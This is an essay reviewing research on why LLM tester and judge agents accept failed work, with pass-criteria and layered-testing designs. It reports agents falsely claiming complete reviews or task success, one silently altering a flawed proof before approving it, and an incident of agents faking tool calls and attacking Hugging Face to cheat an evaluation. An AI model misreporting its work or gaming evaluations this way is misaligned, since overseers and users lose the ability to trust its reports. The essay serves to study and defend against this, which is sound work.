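Many builders have no programmed ground truth and want to use an LLM judge to decide which tasks were solved. Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.58 with the message left in, and 0.63 when shown the full task specification, including the expected actions.

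This appears to be because judges reward the confident language in false claims. Advani also had them compare false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had failed. The AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the judges usually scored the false successes higher.

Advani's AppWorld result is weaker than it seems. The judges read only the sequence of actions, and the best AUROC was 0.54. But the test contained no solved tasks, so a perfect judge would have rated every run as failed and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, do suggest a bias towards runs with false claims, which Advani attributes to longer and more complex sequences of actions.

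Advani also recommends a simple classifier based on word statistics, which found 72% of false successes on τ²-bench when it flagged 10% of the runs. The best judge found 13%. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could not have found more than about a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still has the better AUROC, 0.83, which does not depend on the proportion of false successes. Its AUROC falls to between 0.66 and 0.70 when the classifier is transferred between airline and retail tasks.

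Zhang and colleagues' verifier did considerably better on the same benchmark, though it saw only the last few messages. It rejected 63% of the failed episodes it checked and 17% of the solved ones. It probably did better because in some of its failed episodes the agent had admitted failure or handed the customer to a human, which is easy to see from the last messages. Advani's main test left such cases out. A sample with many of them will therefore give a misleadingly low false acceptance rate. A builder should report the rate separately for failures in which the worker claimed success, since users are likely to believe those claims.

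The same bias makes a judge a poor substitute for ground truth. In the example where the tester passes 36 of 60 failed tasks, if a judge wrongly accepts half of those 36 and labels every other task correctly, it will count only 42 failures, 18 of which the tester passed. The false acceptance rate will appear to be 43% when it is really 60%, and 76% of the tester's passes will appear correct when only 51% are. More runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

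Newer judges may be less easily misled, and a builder can test this on runs with known outcomes, including some that contain confident false claims. As a simple precaution, the builder can also remove the worker's closing message and the tester's verdict from what the judge reads. The judge is more reliable when it explains failures that a program has already established, as in *DeployBench*.

Where no program can establish the outcome, people can check a random sample of the tester's passes by using the finished work. This estimates the share of passes that are false without requiring either of the tester's error rates. If 20 of 100 sampled passes are false, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 29%, which is often precise enough to decide whether to rely on the tester. To estimate how much good work the tester rejects, they would also have to check a sample of its rejections.

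## Why tester agents pass failed work

A false acceptance rate measures how often a tester passes failed work, but builders also need to know why in order to fix the problem. The tester may have had no criteria to apply, or it may have based its expectations on the faulty code. It may have skipped the defective part, or examined it and approved the work anyway. Language models may also tend to approve work in general, and training or the workflow may reward an agent for finishing. A single run can have more than one of these causes.

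A builder can separate the causes by changing one thing about the tester at a time, applying it again to the same set of solved and failed runs, and counting how many verdicts change.

### No task criteria, or no way to run the product

A tester told only to "check the program" has to invent its own criteria, and the easiest ones, such as whether the code compiles, apply to every program. A tester with good criteria but no way to run the product can only read the work and guess. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues tested was in this position because it could not look at the shop's database.

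Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check against the user's high-level objective, which ChatDev's testing lacked, raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. Their appendix describes the change differently, as a new workflow in which the agents keep revising until the CTO agent confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, up to a limit. So the gain may come from a better criterion, from extra rounds of revision, or from both. It could also be chance, since the benchmark had only 32 tasks and successes rose from 8 to 13.

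Tester agents sometimes pass work that fails an explicitly stated criterion. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle with a new five-letter word every day, and the program it produced used a fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank, the finished program still had one, along with new errors, even though ChatDev's tester receives the user's request.

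A builder can check whether false acceptances come from missing criteria or missing access to the product by giving the tester a written list of task criteria, then a running copy of the product, then both. If the list alone removes most false acceptances, the tester lacked the criteria. If only the running product helps, the tester could already identify what to check but had no way to check it. If neither helps, as the Wordle case suggests can happen, the false acceptances have another cause.

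### Expected results copied from the code

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over €50, but the coder writes a function that also gives it on orders of exactly €50. A tester reads the function and writes a test asserting that a €50 order ships free, and the test passes. It looks better than most of the superficial checks described earlier because it runs the faulty line and has a definite expected value, but the tester took that value from the faulty code.

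A test oracle is the source of a test's expected results. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), earlier experiments found that oracles written by language models tend to capture what a program does rather than what its users intended. In one of these experiments, tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. Copying from the code can't be the only reason tests miss faults, because even at the 25% rate they missed three quarters of them.

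Many test generators nevertheless work from the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 techniques for generating oracles with language models, and 60% of them include the code of the method under test in the prompt, which helps the model understand what it is testing. Developers also tend to judge these generators by whether the tests pass and cover the changed code, and the free-delivery test would do well on both.

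In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), five models wrote test oracles for ten real bugs in a Java library, working from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code or any examples. The oracles matched the requirement more closely than they matched the faulty program, though results varied a lot by bug and by model. The conditions were favourable because the requirements came from comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, so each one described the behaviour that was wrong. A user's request seldom does that.

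To check whether a tester copies its expected results from the code, a builder can give it the faulty program and, in a separate session, a repaired one. The request is the same both times, so the expected results should be too. If they change with the code, the tester is copying them. If the tester makes the same mistake before it has seen any code, it has misread the request in the same way as the coder, and hiding the code won't help.

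### Work the tester never opened

A tester may know what to look for but never look where the defect is. The best evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026). Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, consists of five reviewing jobs: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a release check on a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and the planning of a software team's next stretch of work. Each job involves 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. The largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models, so lack of room did not keep those models from reading every file.

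The agents were reporting on their own reviews, so the results are about workers' claims. But testers also review work, and the release check ends in a go/no-go verdict.

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each job and compared the final reports with the record of tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if a tool's output contained even one line unique to it. Even by this standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

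Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Together with the overall counts, these figures imply that agents had not fully read the evidence for about four fifths of the defects they missed. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file, but 17.8% of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the lines.

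An obvious remedy is to divide the files among subagents, agents that the main agent starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 additional runs, requiring the main agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding it from using them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched per run, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
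| Lines read per run, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but did not make the reports on incomplete reviews less likely to be misleading. For the three Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 65% to 88% with subagents. For the three GPT models, it was above 90% with and without subagents. The reviews that remained incomplete despite subagents may have been unusual, so the rise does not prove that subagents make a given report worse. A user would also have received fewer misleading reports overall, 183 instead of 276, because more reviews were complete.

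One possible reason is that the main agent relies on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, according to which the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, but they did not test whether this explains their result. The rates apply to demanding reviews, since simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

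Incomplete coverage is the easiest cause to establish because the trace lists what the tester opened. To confirm it, the builder can give the tester only the relevant files. Smyth and colleagues validated their planted defects this way, and the model reported every one. If a tester finds the defect in a short assignment but misses it in the full one, it needs smaller assignments or a record of what it has covered.

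### Failures in plain view

Some agents have all the evidence of a failure and still report success. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the coding agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) controlled robot arms, mostly in simulation, on 30 tasks such as setting up dominoes and inserting a graphics card. The agent received new camera images after every movement and had to decide for itself when the task was done. A separate program determined the real outcome from the recorded positions of the objects and did not tell the agent.

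Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. Both agents succeeded in most episodes, so these false claims made up 26.0% of all Claude Code's claims and 21.8% of Codex's.

Bai and colleagues then showed the last images to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session, with the instruction and hint the agent had received. This judge detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, respectively, so it was not just being strict. Codex and the judge used the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain why the judge detected failures that Codex had missed.

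In one episode, Codex had to build a row of dominoes leading to a bell. It reported that it had placed four upright dominoes and that one had fallen "during handling". The judge saw from the same images that the row was broken. Codex had noticed the fallen domino but did not treat it as a reason to fail the task.

The judge differed from the agent in several ways: it had no record of its own efforts, saw only the final images, and had a single question to answer. The experiment does not show which of these differences helped. The detection rates also cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Neither agent solved one of the missing tasks, folding a T-shirt. Bai and colleagues left out the other six, such as playing a tune, because a final image hardly shows the outcome and the judge rejected many true completions. A tester that lacks evidence can therefore also err by rejecting good work.

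Extra checks on individual actions made little difference. Bai and colleagues added a program that told Claude Code when a grasp or a placement had failed. Going by the published percentages, Claude Code declared success in 14 of 16 failed episodes without these checks and in 13 of 16 with them. The tower can be wrong even if each block was in the gripper at the right moment.

Something similar happens with text. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model corrected the faulty step while restating it, didn't mention the change, and then found nothing wrong. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead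 of checking the text.

A builder can repeat the test from *RUIBench* on any pipeline by giving a fresh copy of the tester's model the same evidence the tester had when it passed the work. If the copy detects the failure, the evidence and the model were good enough, and something about the tester's session caused the mistake. Otherwise, the builder needs clearer evidence or a better model.

### Agreement, self-preference and shared errors

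Even a separate tester with a fresh record may lean towards approval. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models as verifiers of agents that browsed websites, operated a desktop computer or controlled a robot. The verifiers accepted too much work, and some detected only 50% of failures. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. It persisted across more than 13 model families and 28 ways of asking for the verdict. It appeared even when the agent and verifier ran on different models, so a model's preference for its own work can't fully explain it.

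In a second experiment, Andrade and colleagues first had the model describe what success would look like, using only the task and partial information such as the opening screenshot. Then they showed it the whole run and asked for a verdict. Failure detection rose by up to 25 percentage points. This suggests that the bias arises when the model judges a finished run without applying its knowledge of what a good result should look like.

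*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a stronger tendency to accept invalid work. Models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy can hide this, because invalid outputs are often rare. If nine outputs in ten are valid, a judge with these rates is right about 89% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites another experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the errors in models' answers than people did.

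Language models can also write checks that are too strict. The checking programs that Yin and colleagues tested accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions. The models had written these programs without seeing any solutions, so there was no finished work to agree with. This fits the finding that models judge better after stating their expectations, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

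Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output. Many published figures for it are hard to interpret because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) deals with this by using problems with known answers. It found that models sometimes favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. This is a problem for pipelines built from copies of one model, because a task the worker has failed is more likely to be one that the tester would also have failed.

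Two agents can also make the same mistake without either favouring the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten LLM judges were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

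*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models did this more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Shared errors can be harsh as well as lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of judge gave lower grades than human raters and made many of the same mistakes.

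Distinguishing these three tendencies requires different comparisons, all limited to failed work so that a justified preference for better work doesn't distort the results. Passing its own model's failures more often than equally serious failures by other models suggests that the tester has a self-preference. If it passes many failures regardless of which model produced them, but catches more after writing down its expectations, agreement bias is more likely. Shared errors show up as specific failures that testers on different models all pass.

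### What training and the workflow reward

An agent may also pass failed work because passing it finishes the job. In some pipelines, this results from the workflow. Cemri and colleagues saw ChatDev's product officer end discussions with the CEO agent before the two had dealt with all the constraints. They changed the instructions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and also told the verifier to concentrate on edge cases. Success rose from 8 to 11 of the 32 tasks, but that difference is too small to establish an effect with so few tasks. Because they made both changes at once, their effects also can't be separated.

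The argument about training is that developers reward models for work that looks complete, and that the grader often cannot tell whether it is. Doing a tedious job takes a model far more effort than writing that it is done. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to false claims. In specification gaming, the model learns that a convincing report earns the reward even without the work. In goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Doing the work and claiming to have done it therefore always occur together in training, and the difference appears only on harder tasks.

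Both explanations are conjecture. Smyth and colleagues measured how often reports were misleading, and say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work. They cite experiments showing that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it correspondingly more correct. These experiments support one part of the mechanism, but none involved a tester agent.

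The most direct explanation for a particular model comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after this change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues did not run o3 on the same jobs, so the training may have helped while leaving much of the problem in place.

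The argument is also weaker for testers than for workers, because a tester that rejects bad work has done its job, while a worker that admits failure has not done what the user asked. The pressure to pass bad work returns if a rejection means another round of work for the tester. A builder can test this by making the tester's session end as quickly after a rejection as after a pass, and changing nothing else. Testing the effect of training requires two versions of a model that differ only in what the developer rewarded, which few people outside the AI companies can get.

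None of this requires an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if it contradicts the agent's own record, whatever the reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found evidence of deliberate tampering in another setting. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat an evaluation, and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. The incident is a reason to protect logs from the agents that write them, but it is not evidence about why an ordinary tester passes a broken program.

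### Whether better models will solve the problem

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not prevent these failures. They compare a pipeline to an organisation, which can fail badly even if all its members are competent. Their main evidence is that many testers made only superficial checks although they were prompted to be thorough. They also improved ChatDev without changing its model, and found many verification faults in MetaGPT with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

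Their runs on two open models contain evidence for the other side, since Qwen2.5-Coder was much the stronger of the two.

| Faults per 100 runs | With CodeLlama | With Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev: no or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 |
| ChatDev: incorrect verification | 69 | 12 |
| MetaGPT: no or incomplete verification | 55 | 51 |
| MetaGPT: incorrect verification | 56 | 32 |

With the stronger model, ChatDev had about four fifths fewer verification faults. MetaGPT had fewer incorrect checks, but about as many missing ones. A better model probably performs checks better but doesn't add checks that the workflow leaves out. The fault counts come from an LLM annotator's labels and don't measure false acceptances, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

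The effect of a new design can also depend on the model. In a pipeline for mathematics problems, Cemri and colleagues split the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, which was the only agent that could end the conversation. This raised accuracy by less than one percentage point with GPT-4, a gain that could be due to chance, and by 4.6 points with GPT-4o.

The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. In *VerifierBench*, where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement with the correct verdicts scores 100, the 19 models ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 (GPT-6 Astra), and better models wrote better checks. In the controlled runs of *OverclaimBench*, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to give a misleading report when a review was incomplete. The differences were larger when the agents could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Opus 5 gave 36 misleading reports in 100 runs and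 Claude Sonnet 5 gave 62, partly because Opus 5 more often touched every file.

*RUIBench* gives the clearest evidence that design matters. GPT-6 Astra overlooked failures while controlling the robot but recognised most of them in a fresh session. A weak model might have missed them even in a fresh session.

As models improve, their remaining failures may also become harder to catch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias grows with the gap in capability between the agent and the verifier, so a builder who upgrades only one of them may make the tester less reliable.

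The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even when the number of failures falls. *RUIBench* gives an example from agents' claims about their own work. When Claude Code could write short programs for the robot instead of commanding one action at a time, its failures fell from 38 to 22 in 90 episodes, and its false claims of success fell from 27 to 19. The share of failures that it declared successful rose from 71% to 86%. With so few failures, the rise may be due to chance, but a builder who installs a better worker should measure the tester again on new failures, because the old collection will contain many mistakes that the new worker no longer makes.

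## Setting pass criteria and checking software in layers

A tester without criteria tends to invent easy ones, and a tester that takes its expected results from the code may copy the code's faults. Deriving the pass criteria from the user's request before any code exists can reduce both problems. The pipeline can then check the work in layers, starting with whether the program runs and ending with whether it is what the user asked for.

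### From a request to checkable requirements

One task Cemri and colleagues gave ChatDev was "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal" (a window where users type commands and read text). The request doesn't mention checkmate or illegal moves, because anyone who asks for chess expects its rules, but the pass criteria have to state them. Each criterion should name an action and an observable result, so that two testers who try it reach the same verdict.

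| Requirement | Action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The game runs in a terminal | Start it with the documented command on a machine without a graphical display | The board appears and the program asks White for a move |
| Two players take turns | White plays e2–e4, then tries d2–d4 | The program refuses d2–d4 and waits for Black |
| Pieces cannot jump over others, except knights | White tries c1–e3 in the opening position, then again after d2–d4 and a reply | The program refuses the first attempt and accepts the second |
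| Players cannot expose their own king | e2–e4, e7–e5, d1–h5, then Black tries f7–f6 | The program refuses f7–f6 |
| Checkmate ends the game | f2–f3, e7–e5, g2–g4, d8–h4 | The program announces that Black has won and accepts no more moves |

A full list would also cover stalemate, castling, promotion and en passant (a special pawn capture). The fourth row is the hardest to pass by accident. Moving a pawn one square forward is normally legal, but here it opens a line from White's queen to Black's king. A program that checks only how each piece moves would wrongly accept it.

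Some points remain open, such as how players type their moves. The agent that writes the list of criteria can ask the user about them or record its assumptions. A user can correct the list in a few minutes, which is much easier than reviewing code. The agent should write the list without seeing the program, and the worker should not be able to edit it. If a criterion is wrong, it should be corrected to match the request, because otherwise the worker can turn a fault in the program into a requirement.

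In March 2026, Anthropic described a pipeline for writing whole applications that includes a similar step. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator agent writes the code, and an evaluator agent tests it. They work in sprints, each covering one feature. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what to build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents revise this "sprint contract" until they agree, before the generator starts coding. In a run that built a program for making video games, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. An Anthropic design from November 2025, summarised in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, also had a separate agent write a list of features first.

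Anthropic told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would carry over into all the later work. A misunderstanding of the request would carry over in the same way. If the planner mistakenly specifies a game against the computer, the generator and the evaluator can agree on good criteria for the wrong product. The last check should therefore compare the product with the user's own words, even if the specification is longer and more precise.

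### Six layers for one chess program

Cemri and colleagues recommend checking both low-level correctness and high-level objectives. For software, six layers cover the range.

| Layer | Check on the chess program | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Install and start the program on a clean machine | Syntax errors, missing modules | A game with no rules |
| Static analysis (a tool examines the code without running it) | Run a type checker and a tool that finds unused code | Undefined names, calls with the wrong arguments, functions that nothing uses | A bishop that moves like a rook |
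| Unit behaviour | Set up single positions and try legal and illegal moves | Wrong movement rules, moves that expose the king | Correct rules that the game itself never applies |
| Integration | Feed whole games through the program's real input and compare the board after every move | Wrong turn order, a board that does not update, play that continues after checkmate | Instructions that a player cannot understand |
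| Use as a user | A tester agent plays in the terminal without reading the code, and makes typing mistakes | Crashes on bad input, no way to choose a piece when a pawn is promoted | Anything the tester does not try |
| Comparison with the request | Go through the request phrase by phrase and find an observed result for each | A computer opponent instead of a second player, a graphical window instead of a terminal | Wishes the user did not express, rare faults |

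Checking the lower layers first saves money, because no agent is run to play a game that does not start. But a program that passes a lower layer still needs to be checked at the higher ones. About three quarters of the errors in Qian and colleagues' analysis of ChatDev's testing belong to the first two layers, which may be why fixing them barely brought the programs closer to the request.

Chess has unusually good expected results for the unit layer, because the numbers of possible move sequences are published. From the opening position there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, counting each player's move separately. If the program's function for generating legal moves produces different totals, it has a fault. These totals don't test castling, promotion or en passant, which can't happen within the first three moves. Most software has no published reference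 like this, so its expected results have to come from the pass criteria.

Once the tests exist, the first four layers need no judgement. An ordinary script should run them and give the tester agent the raw output, so the agent cannot invent a test result. The agent is more useful in the last two layers, where somebody has to decide what to try and whether the result is what the user meant. After any repair, the script should start again from the first layer. If a layer cannot run, for example because the test machine has no network access, the tester should record an abstention.

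How well the unit and integration layers work depends on the quality of their tests, which need checks of their own.

### MAST's changes to two pipelines

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of change on ChatDev and on their pipeline for mathematics problems. In the first, they rewrote only the agents' instructions, for instance telling ChatDev's tester not to settle for "generic and superficial cases". In the second, they changed the workflow, giving ChatDev the loop that ends with the CTO agent's approval and adding the dedicated verifier to the mathematics pipeline.

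The mathematics pipeline originally had two agents, one able to run Python. The new instructions added a verification section to complete before answering. In the new workflow, the verifier's instructions also forbade basing an answer on assumed values, which was the mistake in the aquarium problem.

| | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | Mathematics, GPT-4 | Mathematics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
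| Original | 25.0% (8 solved) | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New instructions | 34.4% (11 solved) | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New workflow | 40.6% (13 solved) | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The 15.6-point gain on the 32 programs is the best-known result, but the paper explains it in two ways. The main text attributes it to a verification step for the task's high-level objective, while the appendix attributes it to the new workflow with its loop. These could be the same change if the CTO agent compared the program with the request, but it is unclear from the paper whether the agent did that or only read the reviews. A builder who wants to copy the design therefore doesn't know which of the two to use.

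The gain could also be chance. In the most favourable case, the new workflow solved the same eight programs as before plus five more. If each of those five results was equally likely to change in either direction, the probability that all five would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the two-sided p-value of an exact test, and it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the new workflow solved six new programs but failed one of the original eight, the p-value is 0.125. For the new instructions, which solved three more programs, it is at least 0.25.

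HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions with unit tests, leaves little room for improvement. The rise from 89.6% to 91.5% means that about three more functions passed.

The mathematics results are firmer, because Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school problems. With GPT-4, adding a verification section to the instructions raised accuracy by five points, far more than the dedicated verifier, which made no significant difference (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes produced significant gains of about the same size (p = 0.03). The significance tests cover variation between runs on the same problems, so the effect on other problems could differ. Builders have reason to try the rewritten instructions first, since they need no additional agents.

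All these models are old. Cemri and colleagues themselves describe the improvements as insubstantial and call for more thorough verification.

### Checks written with the plan

A later design extends the idea of writing criteria first to every subtask. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called VeriMAP, in which the planner writes the checks together with the plan. It works like this:

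1. The planner divides the task into subtasks and records which depend on which. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and writes checks. A check is a short Python program or, where correctness depends on meaning, an instruction for a language model.
2. An executor agent carries out one subtask. It sees the instruction and the relevant earlier outputs, but not the original request.
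3. A verifier applies the checks. If any of them fails, the executor receives the error message or an explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the last attempt fails too, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan. After five plans the system reports failure.

The planner's instructions call for Python checks of the output's format, its correctness, and edge cases such as empty lists. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, the system ran about 14 Python checks per task.

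An olympiad problem shows why the planner is well placed to write checks. The task was to determine whether there is an *x* for which (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0 holds for no value of *a*. The executor answered 2 and −2. With *x* = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, so 2 is right. With *x* = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, which holds for every *a*, so −2 is wrong. A generic verifier, which was given only the preceding step, accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this step and written a Python check, which exposed the error. The executor corrected its answer on the next attempt.

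Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single agent and two simpler pipelines. All the pipelines in the table used GPT-4.1 as planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as executor. The generic verifier's only criterion was the subtask's instruction.

| Share of tasks solved | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Plan, no verifier | Plan, generic verifier | Plan with its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
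| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The table also gives evidence on whether adding a verifier helps, which the MAST experiments left open. A generic verifier helped greatly with school mathematics but made no difference on the difficult programming tasks, where the planner's checks added 12 points. Compared with the single GPT-4.1 agent, though, the gain is only three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and two of 500 on the olympiad problems.

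Results with other planners are mixed. With o3, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for a single o3 agent, but on HumanEval it fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for a single agent. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already solves a task well, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it.

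They also report how often the checks were wrong, but not the denominators. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier has 71.62% false positives, exactly the share of tasks its pipeline failed. The percentages therefore seem to refer to all 74 tasks, and the generic verifier seems to have passed every failed one. On that reading, the planner's checks passed 17 of 44 failed tasks, a false acceptance rate of 39%. But they also rejected 16 of 30 solved tasks, whereas the generic verifier rejected none of the tasks its pipeline solved.

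On the olympiad problems, this reading gives a false acceptance rate above 90% for both kinds of check, so the example with *x* = −2 is not typical. The HumanEval figures don't fit this reading, because the generic verifier has more false positives there than its pipeline has failures. The rates are therefore estimates, but they suggest that planner-written checks are much better at finding faults in programs than in difficult mathematics, where a planner that cannot solve a problem may be unable to write a check that recognises its solution.

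VeriMAP generally costs more than a single agent, by around a tenth of a cent per task according to Xu and colleagues. Writing the checks makes planning more expensive, but Python checks are cheap to run, so verification on the programming tasks cost less than with the generic verifier. The more demanding checks also led to more planning. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP averaged 1.85 rounds of planning per task, compared with 1.07 for the pipeline with the generic verifier.

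Because every check belongs to a subtask, the design can miss requirements that the planner leaves out. If the planner forgets pawn promotion in a chess game, no subtask includes it and no check tests for it. This kind of pipeline still needs someone to use the finished program and compare it with the request.

### Criteria set by people

Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *VeriLA*, had people write the criteria. Their pipeline for mathematics problems has nine kinds of agent, such as "add", "sort" and "identify operands", each with a defined role, input and output. The criteria belong to the kind of agent, so people write them once and the pipeline reuses them for every task. For "add" there are three:

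- Is the sum correct?
- Is the output in the right format?
- Does the context contain enough information to do the subtask?

"Identify operands", which extracts the numbers from the question, has five criteria, including whether the values are accurate and whether all the necessary ones are there. In the aquarium problem, these criteria trace the error to the agent that first wrote down 20 dollars. The agent that later added up the costs did the arithmetic correctly.

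VeriLA first has GPT-4o answer these questions to score an output on each criterion. It then adds measures of the agent's confidence and of the subtask's place in the plan, for 26 features in total. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these features to predict whether people would consider the subtask failed. Sung and colleagues trained it on outputs that people had labelled.

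The classifier averaged about 88% accuracy across four collections of problems. Its accuracy fell most when Sung and colleagues removed the scores for the human-written criteria. Measures of consistency, which required running the same prompt five times, had very little effect on accuracy, so a builder with a similar system could probably skip the repeated runs.

The 88% figure measures overall accuracy, not how often the classifier passes failed work. The test was also easier than normal use in two ways. Sung and colleagues removed invalid plans by hand, so the planner's mistakes didn't count. For the GSM8K problems, three crowdworkers labelled each of 1,975 subtasks but agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41). Training and testing used only the 973 subtasks with unanimous labels, which left out the half that people found hardest to judge.

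The main cost is labelling. Each of the 1,975 subtasks needed three labels, so workers earning about $14 an hour made nearly 6,000 judgements for a single collection of problems. Sung and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each collection, so a new domain would probably need new labels. They tested the method only on mathematics and left a user study for later.

Training a classifier on the pass criteria makes most sense when a pipeline repeats a few kinds of subtask thousands of times, but it also helps when people can check only some of the results. VeriLA combines the subtask scores into one score per task, so reviewers can start with the lowest-scoring tasks. No method of combining the scores was best on every dataset, but a simple average was among the most stable. For one-off software requests, people can still write or correct the criteria themselves without training a classifier.

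### Evaluator agents that use the application

Anthropic's pipeline comes closest to covering the top layers automatically. Its evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server's interfaces and the state of the database. Then it grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, taking into account the bugs it found. If any score falls below the minimum for that criterion, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

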